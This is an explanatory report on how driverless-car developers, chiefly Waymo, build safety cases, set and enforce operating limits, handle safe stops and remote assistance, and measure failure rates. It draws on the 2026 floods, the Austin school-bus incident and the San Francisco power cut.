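The process criteria concern the quality and completeness of the engineering work. They matter most for dangers too rare to show up in driving data, but even if a team completes every analysis on its list, the list itself may be incomplete. Favarò and colleagues also count field safety as a process criterion, because the review rates how well the monitoring programme works as well as what it finds.

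The performance criteria are predictions about how the new release will drive. To predict collision risk, Waymo combines real crashes with simulated ones, in which engineers replay a near miss to estimate how it could have ended. It also checks whether the new release does worse than earlier ones. The high-severity assessment includes an estimate of how fast staff are still discovering new dangerous scenarios. If the rate stays high, many such scenarios probably remain undiscovered.

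Passing a stopped school bus without hitting or nearly hitting anyone adds nothing to the predicted crash rate. It also falls outside the collision avoidance tests, which cover conflicts that other road users start. The natural place to catch it is the rules-of-the-road criterion, where Waymo can measure success per encounter. But Waymo compares rates with targets only for "prioritized compliance behaviors", so catching it depends largely on which rules are on that list and how strict the targets are. The paper includes neither the list nor any numerical target.

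### Who approves a release, and how

Three tiers of staff take part in the decision. The technical specialist responsible for each method runs it, proposes targets and writes a report on the release under review. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reads the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then decides. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to move a target after seeing a disappointing result. When it approves a release, it can limit how widely and quickly the software is deployed.

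Waymo doesn't add the twelve results into one score, because there is no accepted way to combine such different risks and the criteria are at different stages of maturity. A new criterion usually starts as background information and enters the formal review only after staff have gained confidence in it.

Another reason to avoid a single score is that it can hide a serious failure on one criterion. If Waymo graded each of its twelve criteria out of 100 and required an average of 90, a release could pass with 95 on eleven of them and 40 on the rules of the road, even if the 40 reflected repeated failures to stop for school buses. People reading the reports can notice such a result and decide that the other eleven don't make up for it.

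The board's members can also talk themselves into accepting a bad result. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom establishes unreasonable risk and that no criterion formally takes precedence over the rest. They add that single events have in the past blocked a whole deployment or restricted one already under way, so the board can evidently act on one bad result. Outsiders cannot judge whether it does so consistently. A published minimum standard for a few behaviours, including stopping for school buses, would give them something to check and still let the board use its judgement on everything else.

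### How other frameworks differ

UL 4600 is the main American standard on safety cases for autonomous vehicles. Underwriters Laboratories developed it with Philip Koopman, the critic of net-risk reasoning. It consists largely of prompts, which list topics that a developer's safety case should either address or explain why they don't apply. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case and calls for developers to add topics of their own. The standard covers the vehicle and any services and support processes that affect safety, so it suits taxis that sometimes rely on a person's advice. Like Waymo's paper, it does not specify how many crashes are too many.

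The latest edition listed in June 2026 was the third, from March 2023, which added driverless trucks. ISO has since published two related documents. PAS 8800, from 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and TS 5083, from 2025, is a technical specification on the design and testing of automated driving systems. According to Loba and colleagues, work on the safety argument under PAS 8800 continues through the whole life of the system.

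Aurora, a US developer of driverless trucks, has published the structure of the claims in its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient in normal driving, fail safely, keep improving, withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy company. Readers can check this structure for gaps, but Aurora has not published the underlying evidence. Waymo has published more about its methods and less about its claims, and Favarò and colleagues call their 2023 account of its safety case "a methods paper, not a results paper".

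England's health service has for years required safety cases for health software under two standards. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital or clinic that puts the product into use. Both organisations must keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report and appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management.

The split is useful because the two organisations control different hazards. If a clinic adopted retinal screening software like IDx-DR, the manufacturer would have to address diseased eyes that the software misses, while the clinic would have to address blurred photographs and patients who test positive but never get an appointment. A robotaxi company that develops its own driving system and runs its own fleet has both roles, so no separate customer has to check that the product is safe where it will be used.

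The University of York's method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), is narrower than any of these. It covers a component that has learned its task from data, such as the part of a car's software that recognises school buses. Developers first define what the component must do for the whole vehicle to be safe, then turn that into measurable requirements. They justify their choice of training data, the training, the tests and finally how they built the component into the vehicle. Loba and colleagues explain that each stage produces evidence for a ready-made GSN pattern.

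In the school-bus fragment, AMLAS would provide most of the support for the first subclaim. At the data stage, developers should discover if all their pictures show one district's buses. AMLAS helps much less with the other subclaims, because a car with a perfect bus detector can still move off too soon.

### Bias, paperwork and private evidence

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers look for ways it could cause harm. In a 2020 white paper, to which Favarò and colleagues respond, she also argues that GSN's neat tree of claims can make the bias worse.

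In response, Waymo writes its safety case in tables, where each argument has a column for its limitations and another for counter-arguments. Certified safety experts who did not develop the methods write the case, the owners of the methods check that it describes them correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

These measures should help, because an author with no stake in a test is freer to call it weak. But everyone involved works for Waymo, and the template describes the counter-argument column as notes on why the company rejected the alternatives. Explaining why one test method is better than another is different from listing what would show that the car is unsafe. The stronger answer to Leveson is a register of defeaters, including those nobody can yet rule out, that stays open until someone has dealt with each one.

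The second criticism is that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Those responsible had treated the work as a formality because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. Loba and colleagues cite the review as a warning against gathering the available evidence and then building an argument to fit it.

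The same complacency could take hold at a robotaxi company with an excellent crash record. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to remind authors to look for risks. A claim with an indicator attached is also harder to treat as a formality, because someone has to reopen the argument if the indicator's limit is breached.

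Favarò and colleagues accept that a well-made argument does not prove that a driving system is good. To judge the system, an outsider needs to see the evidence, and developers keep most of it private. They have some legitimate reasons, including protecting trade secrets and the privacy of people the cars film. The usual compromise is to let an auditor examine the evidence on the public's behalf.

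Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. For the safety case programme, the auditors reviewed policy documents on how staff create claims, identify evidence and manage the process, and interviewed employees to check that they followed the policies. They compared the programme with guidance from an industry consortium and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard on assurance cases. For remote assistance, they examined training and working practices and spent several days watching operations.

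Waymo's announcement doesn't mention any check of driving performance, the numerical targets or whether particular claims in the safety case are true. As described, the audit supports the claim that Waymo has a sound process for arguing that its cars are safe, but it adds little to the evidence that they are safe. The remote assistance audit covered training and procedures, so it could not establish how often workers answer wrongly. About two months later, the remote worker gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. That one mistake illustrates the audit's limits but doesn't discredit it.

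An earlier review went further in that TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course tests of whether the car recognised police officers' instructions and coped with accident scenes, according to a statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). In a comparable audit of the school-bus claim, the auditor would choose the test scenarios, see the failure rate and compare it with a target Waymo had set beforehand.

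### Where the law requires a safety case

Until recently, developers mostly wrote safety cases by choice or to satisfy a customer. The European Union was an early exception; its 2022 type-approval rules for automated vehicles require a safety argument, according to Loba and colleagues.

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case and a safety management system, meaning the company's standing arrangements for handling risk. According to a report of the forum's March session, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on these two elements and on monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Manufacturers must show that the system poses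 no unreasonable risk, and according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), it must also drive at least as well as a competent human.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, under the draft, authorities would assess the manufacturer's evidence, including whether simulations were realistic enough to rely on, and could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. This partly answers the complaint about private evidence, because officials with the power to refuse approval can see it, although the public still may not.

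The rules' legal force varies by country because the forum adopted the same text under two treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries in the 1958 agreement will accept vehicles approved in one another's territory. An official told AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but WAM gave a date about a month after the vote. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. A country that votes for a rule under that agreement must consider adopting it into its own law but may decide not to.

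Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise self-driving vehicles. The government must write safety principles aimed at making the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The act leaves it to regulations to specify much of what applicants must show. The Law Commissions' 2022 report, which led to the act, had recommended that every applicant submit a safety case.

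In the United States, the states have moved further than the federal government. California already requires permits for testing and deployment, and in April 2025 its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed making a safety case part of the application. The US Department of Transportation's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked for views on the draft UN rules and on how the US position might relate to future domestic action. Members of Congress have also proposed national frameworks for driverless vehicles, but these would bind developers only if enacted.

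## Operational design domains: setting the limits of operation

A driverless car's safety case holds only within the car's operational design domain (ODD), much as the case for a medical device holds only for its intended use.

### What a specification contains

SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, says that an ODD can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives developers a shared vocabulary for these limits under three main headings: scenery (road types, junctions, tunnels, roadworks), environmental conditions (weather, light, smoke or dust, radio connection) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed).

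A short specification for an imaginary city robotaxi might look like this:

| Attribute | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | A mapped area of 50 square miles | Everywhere else, and two creek crossings within the area |
| Road type | City streets and car parks | Freeways, ramps, unpaved roads |
| Speed limit | Up to 40 mph | Above 40 mph |
| Weather | Dry, or rain up to 0.3 inches an hour | Heavier rain, snow, ice, any flash flood warning |
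| Road surface | Dry or wet | Standing water of unknown depth |
| Light | Daylight, and lit streets at night | Unlit streets at night |
| Traffic | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians, emergency vehicles | Crowds filling the road, as at a parade |
| Combined limit | In rain above 0.1 inches an hour, only streets with limits up to 30 mph | Faster streets in that rain |

The numbers matter because software cannot apply a limit such as "bad weather" until somebody defines it. The last row is needed because the car may handle rain and 40 mph roads separately but not together.

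The developer also needs a rule for conditions the table omits, such as a fallen power line. If unlisted conditions count as inside the domain, the car is allowed to operate around hazards that nobody thought to list. Counting them as outside is safer in principle, but the car must then detect that it has met an unlisted condition.

An operator can run a narrower service than the ODD allows. Waymo's cars can drive in heavy rain, but the company may pause them when the rain is intense or flash flooding is possible, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

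### Exclude, restrict or repair

A developer that knows about a failure mode can exclude the condition that causes it, restrict how the car behaves in that condition, or fix the car so that it can handle the condition.

Exclusion is usually the fastest option because it may need only a change to the map or to the rules for sending out cars. In November 2026, Waymo stopped all freeway trips in the US while it worked on a remedy for cars that had entered closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Exclusion reduces service, and it tends to cover far more than the hazard. For example, excluding a road for the whole rainy season avoids water that may lie on it for only a few hours. The developer also gets less experience with the condition it needs to master, and passengers may make the same trip with a human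 driver instead.

Restriction keeps the cars running with more caution. They might slow down, leave larger gaps or request advice from a remote worker. Trips take longer, and the cars hold up other drivers. The developer must also judge correctly that the milder measure is enough, since driving slowly into deep water is still dangerous.

Repair reduces service the least if it works, but it takes the longest, and engineers must check that the new software hasn't made anything else worse. Improving how the software recognizes hazards also involves a trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. Suppose a fleet encounters 1,000 harmless puddles for every flooded road. If its software detects 95% of flooded roads and mistakes 2% of puddles for them, the cars will make about 20 needless stops per flooded road. Engineers could reduce the needless stops to two by making the software less sensitive,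 but it might then detect only 80% of flooded roads.

Waymo may have had this problem. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) reports that some earlier cars stopped dead in traffic because of small puddles. SFist guesses that Waymo overcorrected, which led to cars later driving into flooded roads, but it offers no evidence from Waymo's engineers.

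### Checking the limits while driving

A written limit does nothing until somebody or something applies it on the road. The process has three steps:

1. **Estimate the conditions.** The car uses its sensors and its map. The operator adds forecasts, official alerts and live weather data.
2. **Compare them with the limits.** Software or staff decide whether the car is still inside the domain, or about to leave it.
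3. **Respond.** The car may take another route or, if it has already left the domain, carry out a safe stop. The operator can stop sending cars to an area or withdraw the fleet.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

Loba and colleagues regard some exits from the domain as inevitable on open roads. Detection is the weak point in handling them, because if the truck in their example fails to recognise heavy snow, nothing triggers the safe stop. They suggest improving the sensors or narrowing the domain. Narrowing helps only if the new limit is easier to detect than the old one. A stricter threshold would not help a truck that cannot tell heavy snow from light snow, but its operator could keep it in the depot whenever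 snow is forecast.

The limits also need a margin, because taking cars off the road takes time. Suppose the rain limit is 0.3 inches an hour and cars need twenty minutes to finish their trips and park. If the rainfall rate is rising by 0.1 inches an hour every ten minutes, the operator has to start withdrawing the cars when it reaches 0.1.

Some limits are easy to enforce because the place or time they cover is known in advance, such as a freeway ramp or a school's opening hours. But floodwater, a temporary closure or a police officer's signal can appear anywhere inside the permitted area, and a rule excluding them has no effect until the car recognises them.

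Recognising an officer's signals once may not be enough. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which summarises the company's recall filing, says that passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a collision. The officer's order still applied when the car could no longer see him. The Straits Times reports that Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November.

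### The 2026 floods

By December 2025, Waymo already treated flash flooding as a reason to keep its cars off the road. It paused service in San Francisco that month because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

In February 2026, Waymo began operating in a 60-square-mile area of San Antonio, Texas. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) describes how floodwater caught two of the company's empty cars there in April. The water stranded the first car and swept the second into Salado Creek on 20 April. Nobody was hurt.

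Waymo describes the second in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form on which a company notifies the regulator of a defect. On a road with a 40 mph speed limit, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The first step of monitoring had therefore worked, at least in part, but the car then responded wrongly. According to SFist, Waymo had designed the software to slow for such water but not necessarily to stop. Waymo had restricted the car's behaviour in a condition that it should have excluded from the car's operating limits.

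Waymo left the space for the cause blank. The defect it describes concerns "higher speed roadways", where a car has to recognise water from much further away. A car braking gently on a wet road, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 175 feet to stop from 40 mph, compared with about 68 feet from 25 mph.

The same day, Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude additional conditions that carried a raised risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026) quotes a company statement describing this as limiting access to areas where flash flooding might occur. Because Waymo owns every affected car, it could apply the change to all of them at once. Its Safety Board decided on 24 April to recall 3,791 driving systems. In its acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto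 a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA treats the new limits as an interim remedy and requires Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one. In San Antonio the cars went on driving without passengers.

The hazard recurred a month later in Atlanta, when an empty Waymo got stuck in floodwater during a sudden storm on 20 May. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert and before Waymo's internal triggers took effect. The car stood there for about an hour (Quartz, 2026).

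Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was riding in another Waymo that afternoon, as her newspaper reported in *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The car first tried to pull over for safety but chose a flooded church car park, and a member of staff had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for several minutes and then drove out on its own. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water and got stuck again while cars in the other lane moved through. A human driver eventually took her the rest of the way.

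Her ride went wrong at more than one step. The car entered water at normal speed, which suggests that it had not recognised the water or had badly misjudged it. In the church car park, the car's attempt to reach safety took it into the water. Waymo said that weather service alerts are only one of the inputs it uses, but its other triggers also came too late that day. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked what a car would do if a flood came from something like a burst water main. Weather controls would not help in that case, so the car would have to recognise the water itself.

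Waymo paused service in Atlanta and other southern cities, six in all according to AccuWeather and five according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. It resumed passenger service in San Antonio in September, after updating its weather alerts, flood detection and navigation, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

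A storm in San Francisco tested these measures on 18 November, when 2.31 inches of rain fell downtown, the most for that date since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road. It suspended service shortly after 11 a.m., but the mayor said that at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets. According to Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026), one car stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes still open. Stopping, which the car in San Antonio should have done, kept this car out of the water but made the traffic jam worse.

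Five days later, Waymo paused Bay Area service at 4 a.m., ahead of more forecast storms. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," it said in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Pausing early interrupts more service than waiting for the streets to flood, but it doesn't depend on each car detecting water in time.

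### Trimming the domain after each incident

A critic could conclude from this sequence that Waymo's operating limits are a list of places where its cars have already failed. How much such a list improves safety depends on how the remaining risk is spread across conditions. If 50 conditions cause equal shares of incidents, excluding one prevents only 2% of them, but if two conditions cause most incidents, excluding both makes the service much safer. The exclusions alone don't show which case is closer to the truth. A better guide is how often the fleet still fails in ways nobody had seen before.

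Waymo describes recalls as standard steps in validating and refining its technology as the service grows, according to Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Loba and colleagues, some of whom work for vehicle and mobility companies, make a fuller case for such revisions, arguing that nobody can completely specify an open road environment in advance. Incidents will therefore happen, and the developer should use them to correct both the operating limits and the safety argument. By this reasoning, a domain that never changed would be more worrying than one that did, because it would suggest that the developer wasn't learning.

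That defence is good when the condition comes as a surprise, but weaker for floods, which are a familiar danger to any car. Waymo had paused a whole city's service over a flood warning four months before the car went into Salado Creek, and another of its cars had been stranded in San Antonio earlier that April.

When Waymo excluded a class of roads and conditions on 20 April, it implicitly predicted that its cars would now stay out of dangerous water. What happened in Atlanta was evidence against that prediction. If the flooded streets there were slower roads, the exclusion was too narrow, and if they were higher-speed roads, Waymo did not enforce it in time. Either way, a safety case that relied on the April limits needed revising.

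A narrowed operating domain can therefore support a safety argument if the developer explains why each exclusion covers the whole hazard, shows that it can enforce the limit in time, and accepts later breaches as evidence against the claim. For flooding, Waymo could let outsiders check this by publishing how often its cars encounter standing water and how often they enter it, before and after each change.

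## Safe stops and remote human help

When a driverless car leaves its operational design domain, or cannot continue for some other reason, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. It must be able to do this without human help, because it may have lost contact with remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if nobody responds to one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. His letter is one of seven that developers sent in early 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating their use of remote staff.

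### From detecting a problem to recovering the car

A safe stop has five steps:

1. **Detect the problem.** It might be a broken sensor, a crash, weather outside the limits or a lost connection.
2. **Choose a manoeuvre.** The choice depends on what still works. A car that has lost only its connection can drive on to a suitable place and pull over, as Waymo's cars do. One that has lost its cameras may have to stop where it is.
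3. **Stop.** The car brakes gently enough for drivers behind it to react.
4. **Signal.** It switches on its hazard lights and alerts the operator. Waymo aims to get crash alerts to its staff in about a tenth of a second.
5. **Recover the car.** A remote worker helps it to move again, or a crew collects it.

In the Santa Monica collision, the car stopped in the travel lane almost immediately after hitting the girl. Stopping at once was sensible, but the lane was a poor place to stay. According to the NTSB, a remote worker called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, where it waited for the police.

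Favarò and colleagues distinguish a stop, from which the car can recover, from a stranding, in which somebody has to retrieve it.

### When stopping is dangerous

How safe a stop is depends heavily on where it happens. An approaching driver at 25 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 90 feet to stop. At 65 mph the same driver needs about 375 feet, so a car stopped in a freeway lane just beyond a bend may come into view too late for the driver to stop.

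On a level crossing, stopping can be the worst choice, because a train cannot steer around the car. The car should wait in front of the tracks until there is room for it on the other side. If something goes wrong halfway across, it should usually keep going until it is clear of the tracks.

Emergency access is harder to plan for because emergency vehicles may need any street without warning. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

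Waymo has built a tool for cars that stop in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained worker can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Moving 50 feet this way takes about 17 seconds. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### Advice or control

Remote assistance is only advice, and the ADS goes on driving. In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates.

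In a typical case described in Motional's letter to Markey, a robotaxi encounters unusual traffic controls at a pickup area, stops, and sends a remote worker its view of the scene with a proposed plan. The worker approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The software then checks that path against sensor data, and the car stays put if something is in the way. Waymo's cars also send simpler requests, such as to check whether the cabin is clean. Waymo told Markey that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

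Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. A worker can take control when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for a crew, but it makes the security and speed of the connection more important. Aurora has no remote driving function, so an intruder could not use one to steer a truck.

Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) compares the developers' replies and adds figures that they supplied later.

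| Developer | Location of remote staff | Remote driving | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
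| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 333 |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay, in which a car at 65 mph covers about 29 feet, can make remote driving dangerous. It found no equivalent limit for remote assistance. For a stopped car waiting for advice, the extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines makes little difference, because the worker takes seconds to look at the scene and reply. Those seconds matter more because a cyclist may arrive or a bus driver may switch on the lights before the answer reaches the car, so the software has to check the advice against the current scene.

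About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines. They hold Philippine driving licences and learn local US road rules, while a US team handles crashes and other complex events. Markey's office objects to this, saying that no other developer in its survey uses overseas staff. Waymo's workers must pass a test for each type of request and retrain every six months, and those who make a mistake lose their certification until they complete remedial training. Motional's initial training takes about 60 days.

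Working conditions vary too. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. No federal standards cover any of this. In March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and announced that he was preparing a bill on the location, qualifications and response delays of remote staff, according to his office.

### The wrong answer in Austin

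The remote worker who misidentified the school bus on 12 January 2026 was in Novi, Michigan, so a ban on overseas staff would not have prevented the mistake. According to the NTSB, the bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop, and three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

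Another vehicle passed the bus while the Waymo waited for a remote worker to answer its query about the bus. After the worker answered "No", the Waymo drove past with the bus's stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. It was a clear day. The incident happened a month after Waymo's recall over the wider school-bus defect.

The NTSB's account was still preliminary in early September 2026, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final report by November. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the full investigation to take 12 to 24 months. It may explain what the worker saw and why the answer was wrong.

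Every developer assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The assurance is more convincing when the car can check the advice with its sensors. If a worker suggests a path through a parked van, for example, the sensors can detect the van. But the car's question in Austin was about the signals, and if its software couldn't reliably tell whether they were active, it had little to check the answer against. The question also covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so the "No" didn't show which part the worker had got wrong.

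The remote worker is therefore a part of the system with its own error rate. Suppose cars ask remote workers whether a stopped bus is loading children in 1,000 cases where it is, and the workers wrongly answer "No" 1% of the time. On average, ten cars would drive past. If a second worker had to confirm every "No", and the two made mistakes independently, the expected number would fall to 0.1. The real improvement would be smaller because both workers would be looking at the same unclear image.

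Alternatively, the car could stay stopped whenever its software suspects active signals, whatever the worker says, but it would then sometimes wait unnecessarily behind a parked bus. Waymo measures its workers on correctness and handling time but hasn't published their error rate, so outsiders can't tell how much either safeguard would help.

### The San Francisco power cut

Second checks also take staff time, which can run out when many cars need help at once. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker first. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike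 in these requests created a backlog. Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event affects many units that would normally have problems at different times. Waymo has four remote assistance centres that can take over one another's work. This protects the service if one centre fails, but not if demand exceeds their combined capacity.

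City officials discussed the consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) instead describes more than 1,500 stalled vehicles, which would have been about half of Waymo's national fleet. Wang's figure is more plausible because one car can stall several times. It implies roughly one long stoppage for every four or five dark signals crossed.

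Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency management department called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved two more. Some robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

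Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it gave the cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also increased training for hotline staff and began ranking problems by priority. Its representatives said it could now bring in more staff during major incidents but gave no numbers. They did not commit to the city's request to feed its "avoid the area" alerts into Waymo's software.

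From 1 July 2026, a California law required operators of driverless cars to connect first responders with a person within 30 seconds. Traffic jams on 4 July added to public scrutiny of the cars (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). That month, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill for national standards to stop driverless cars from impeding emergency operations (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*).

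### How many remote workers a fleet needs

All seven developers refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help, and Waymo called the figure a trade secret. However, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 workers on duty at any time and more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy workers on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, which limits help to an average of less than 1.8 minutes per ride. The cars therefore cannot rely on continuous human supervision, but they could still make frequent short requests.

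The number of workers busy at once is:

A = N × r × m / 60

N is the number of vehicles on the road, r is the requests per vehicle-hour, and m is the minutes each request takes. The example below uses Waymo's fleet size of 3,000 and assumes every car is in service. The other inputs are invented.

| Situation | Vehicles | Requests per vehicle-hour | Minutes per request | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
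| Normal day, whole fleet | 3,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Power cut, affected city | 800 | 12 | 1 | 160 |
| Power cut, all other cities | 2,200 | 2 | 0.5 | 37 |
| Affected city, with nine in ten requests removed | 800 | 1.2 | 1 | 16 |

Seventy workers can easily cope on a normal day, but the fleet needs 197 during the power cut. If 37 of the 70 keep serving the other cities, the remaining 33 can answer 33 requests a minute in the affected one. Once a queue has formed, each of the 800 cars there gets an answer about every 24 minutes. It drives for five minutes before it needs help again, then stands still for the other 19.

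Hiring for the peak would nearly triple the number of workers on duty, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day. Removing nine in ten requests cuts the total needed to 53, which helps explain why Waymo changed its software. But the cars must then cross dark intersections safely without confirmation, and Waymo's safety case needs evidence that they can. The operator could also withdraw cars as soon as requests start to rise, if the cars can find somewhere to park without waiting for advice.

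An earthquake could cut both the power and the mobile network, and then even a large remote staff could not reach the cars. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should respond to the failures in the power cut by requiring proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. A useful test would disconnect many cars at once, with traffic lights out and some roads blocked, and measure how many park clear of emergency routes on their own.

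## Measuring how often the system fails

An acceptance criterion such as "no more than one missed school bus in 1,000" is useful only if the developer can measure the failure rate. Before release, the developer has to estimate the rate from tests and simulations. After release, it can count real failures, but the worst ones are so rare that a fleet may drive for years before the count gives a reliable estimate of their rate.

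### Tests before release

In a scenario test, engineers stage one situation, such as a cyclist swerving around a parked van, and check how the car responds. They can repeat it in rain or darkness without waiting for it to happen in traffic. But to estimate a fleet's average crash rate from the results, they need to know how often each situation occurs on the road. A car that passes 990 of 1,000 scenarios may be excellent if the ten failures all involve rare events, but an ordinary left turn among them could make it dangerous. The results also don't cover situations that nobody thought to stage.

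Simulation can cover far more situations than a test track. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced a human driver with its own software. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. The first result is partly expected, because software that never speeds or drinks will rarely start a crash that began with speeding or drinking. The sample also includes only crashes that happened with human drivers, so it can't show how often the software makes mistakes of its own, such as driving into a flooded road.

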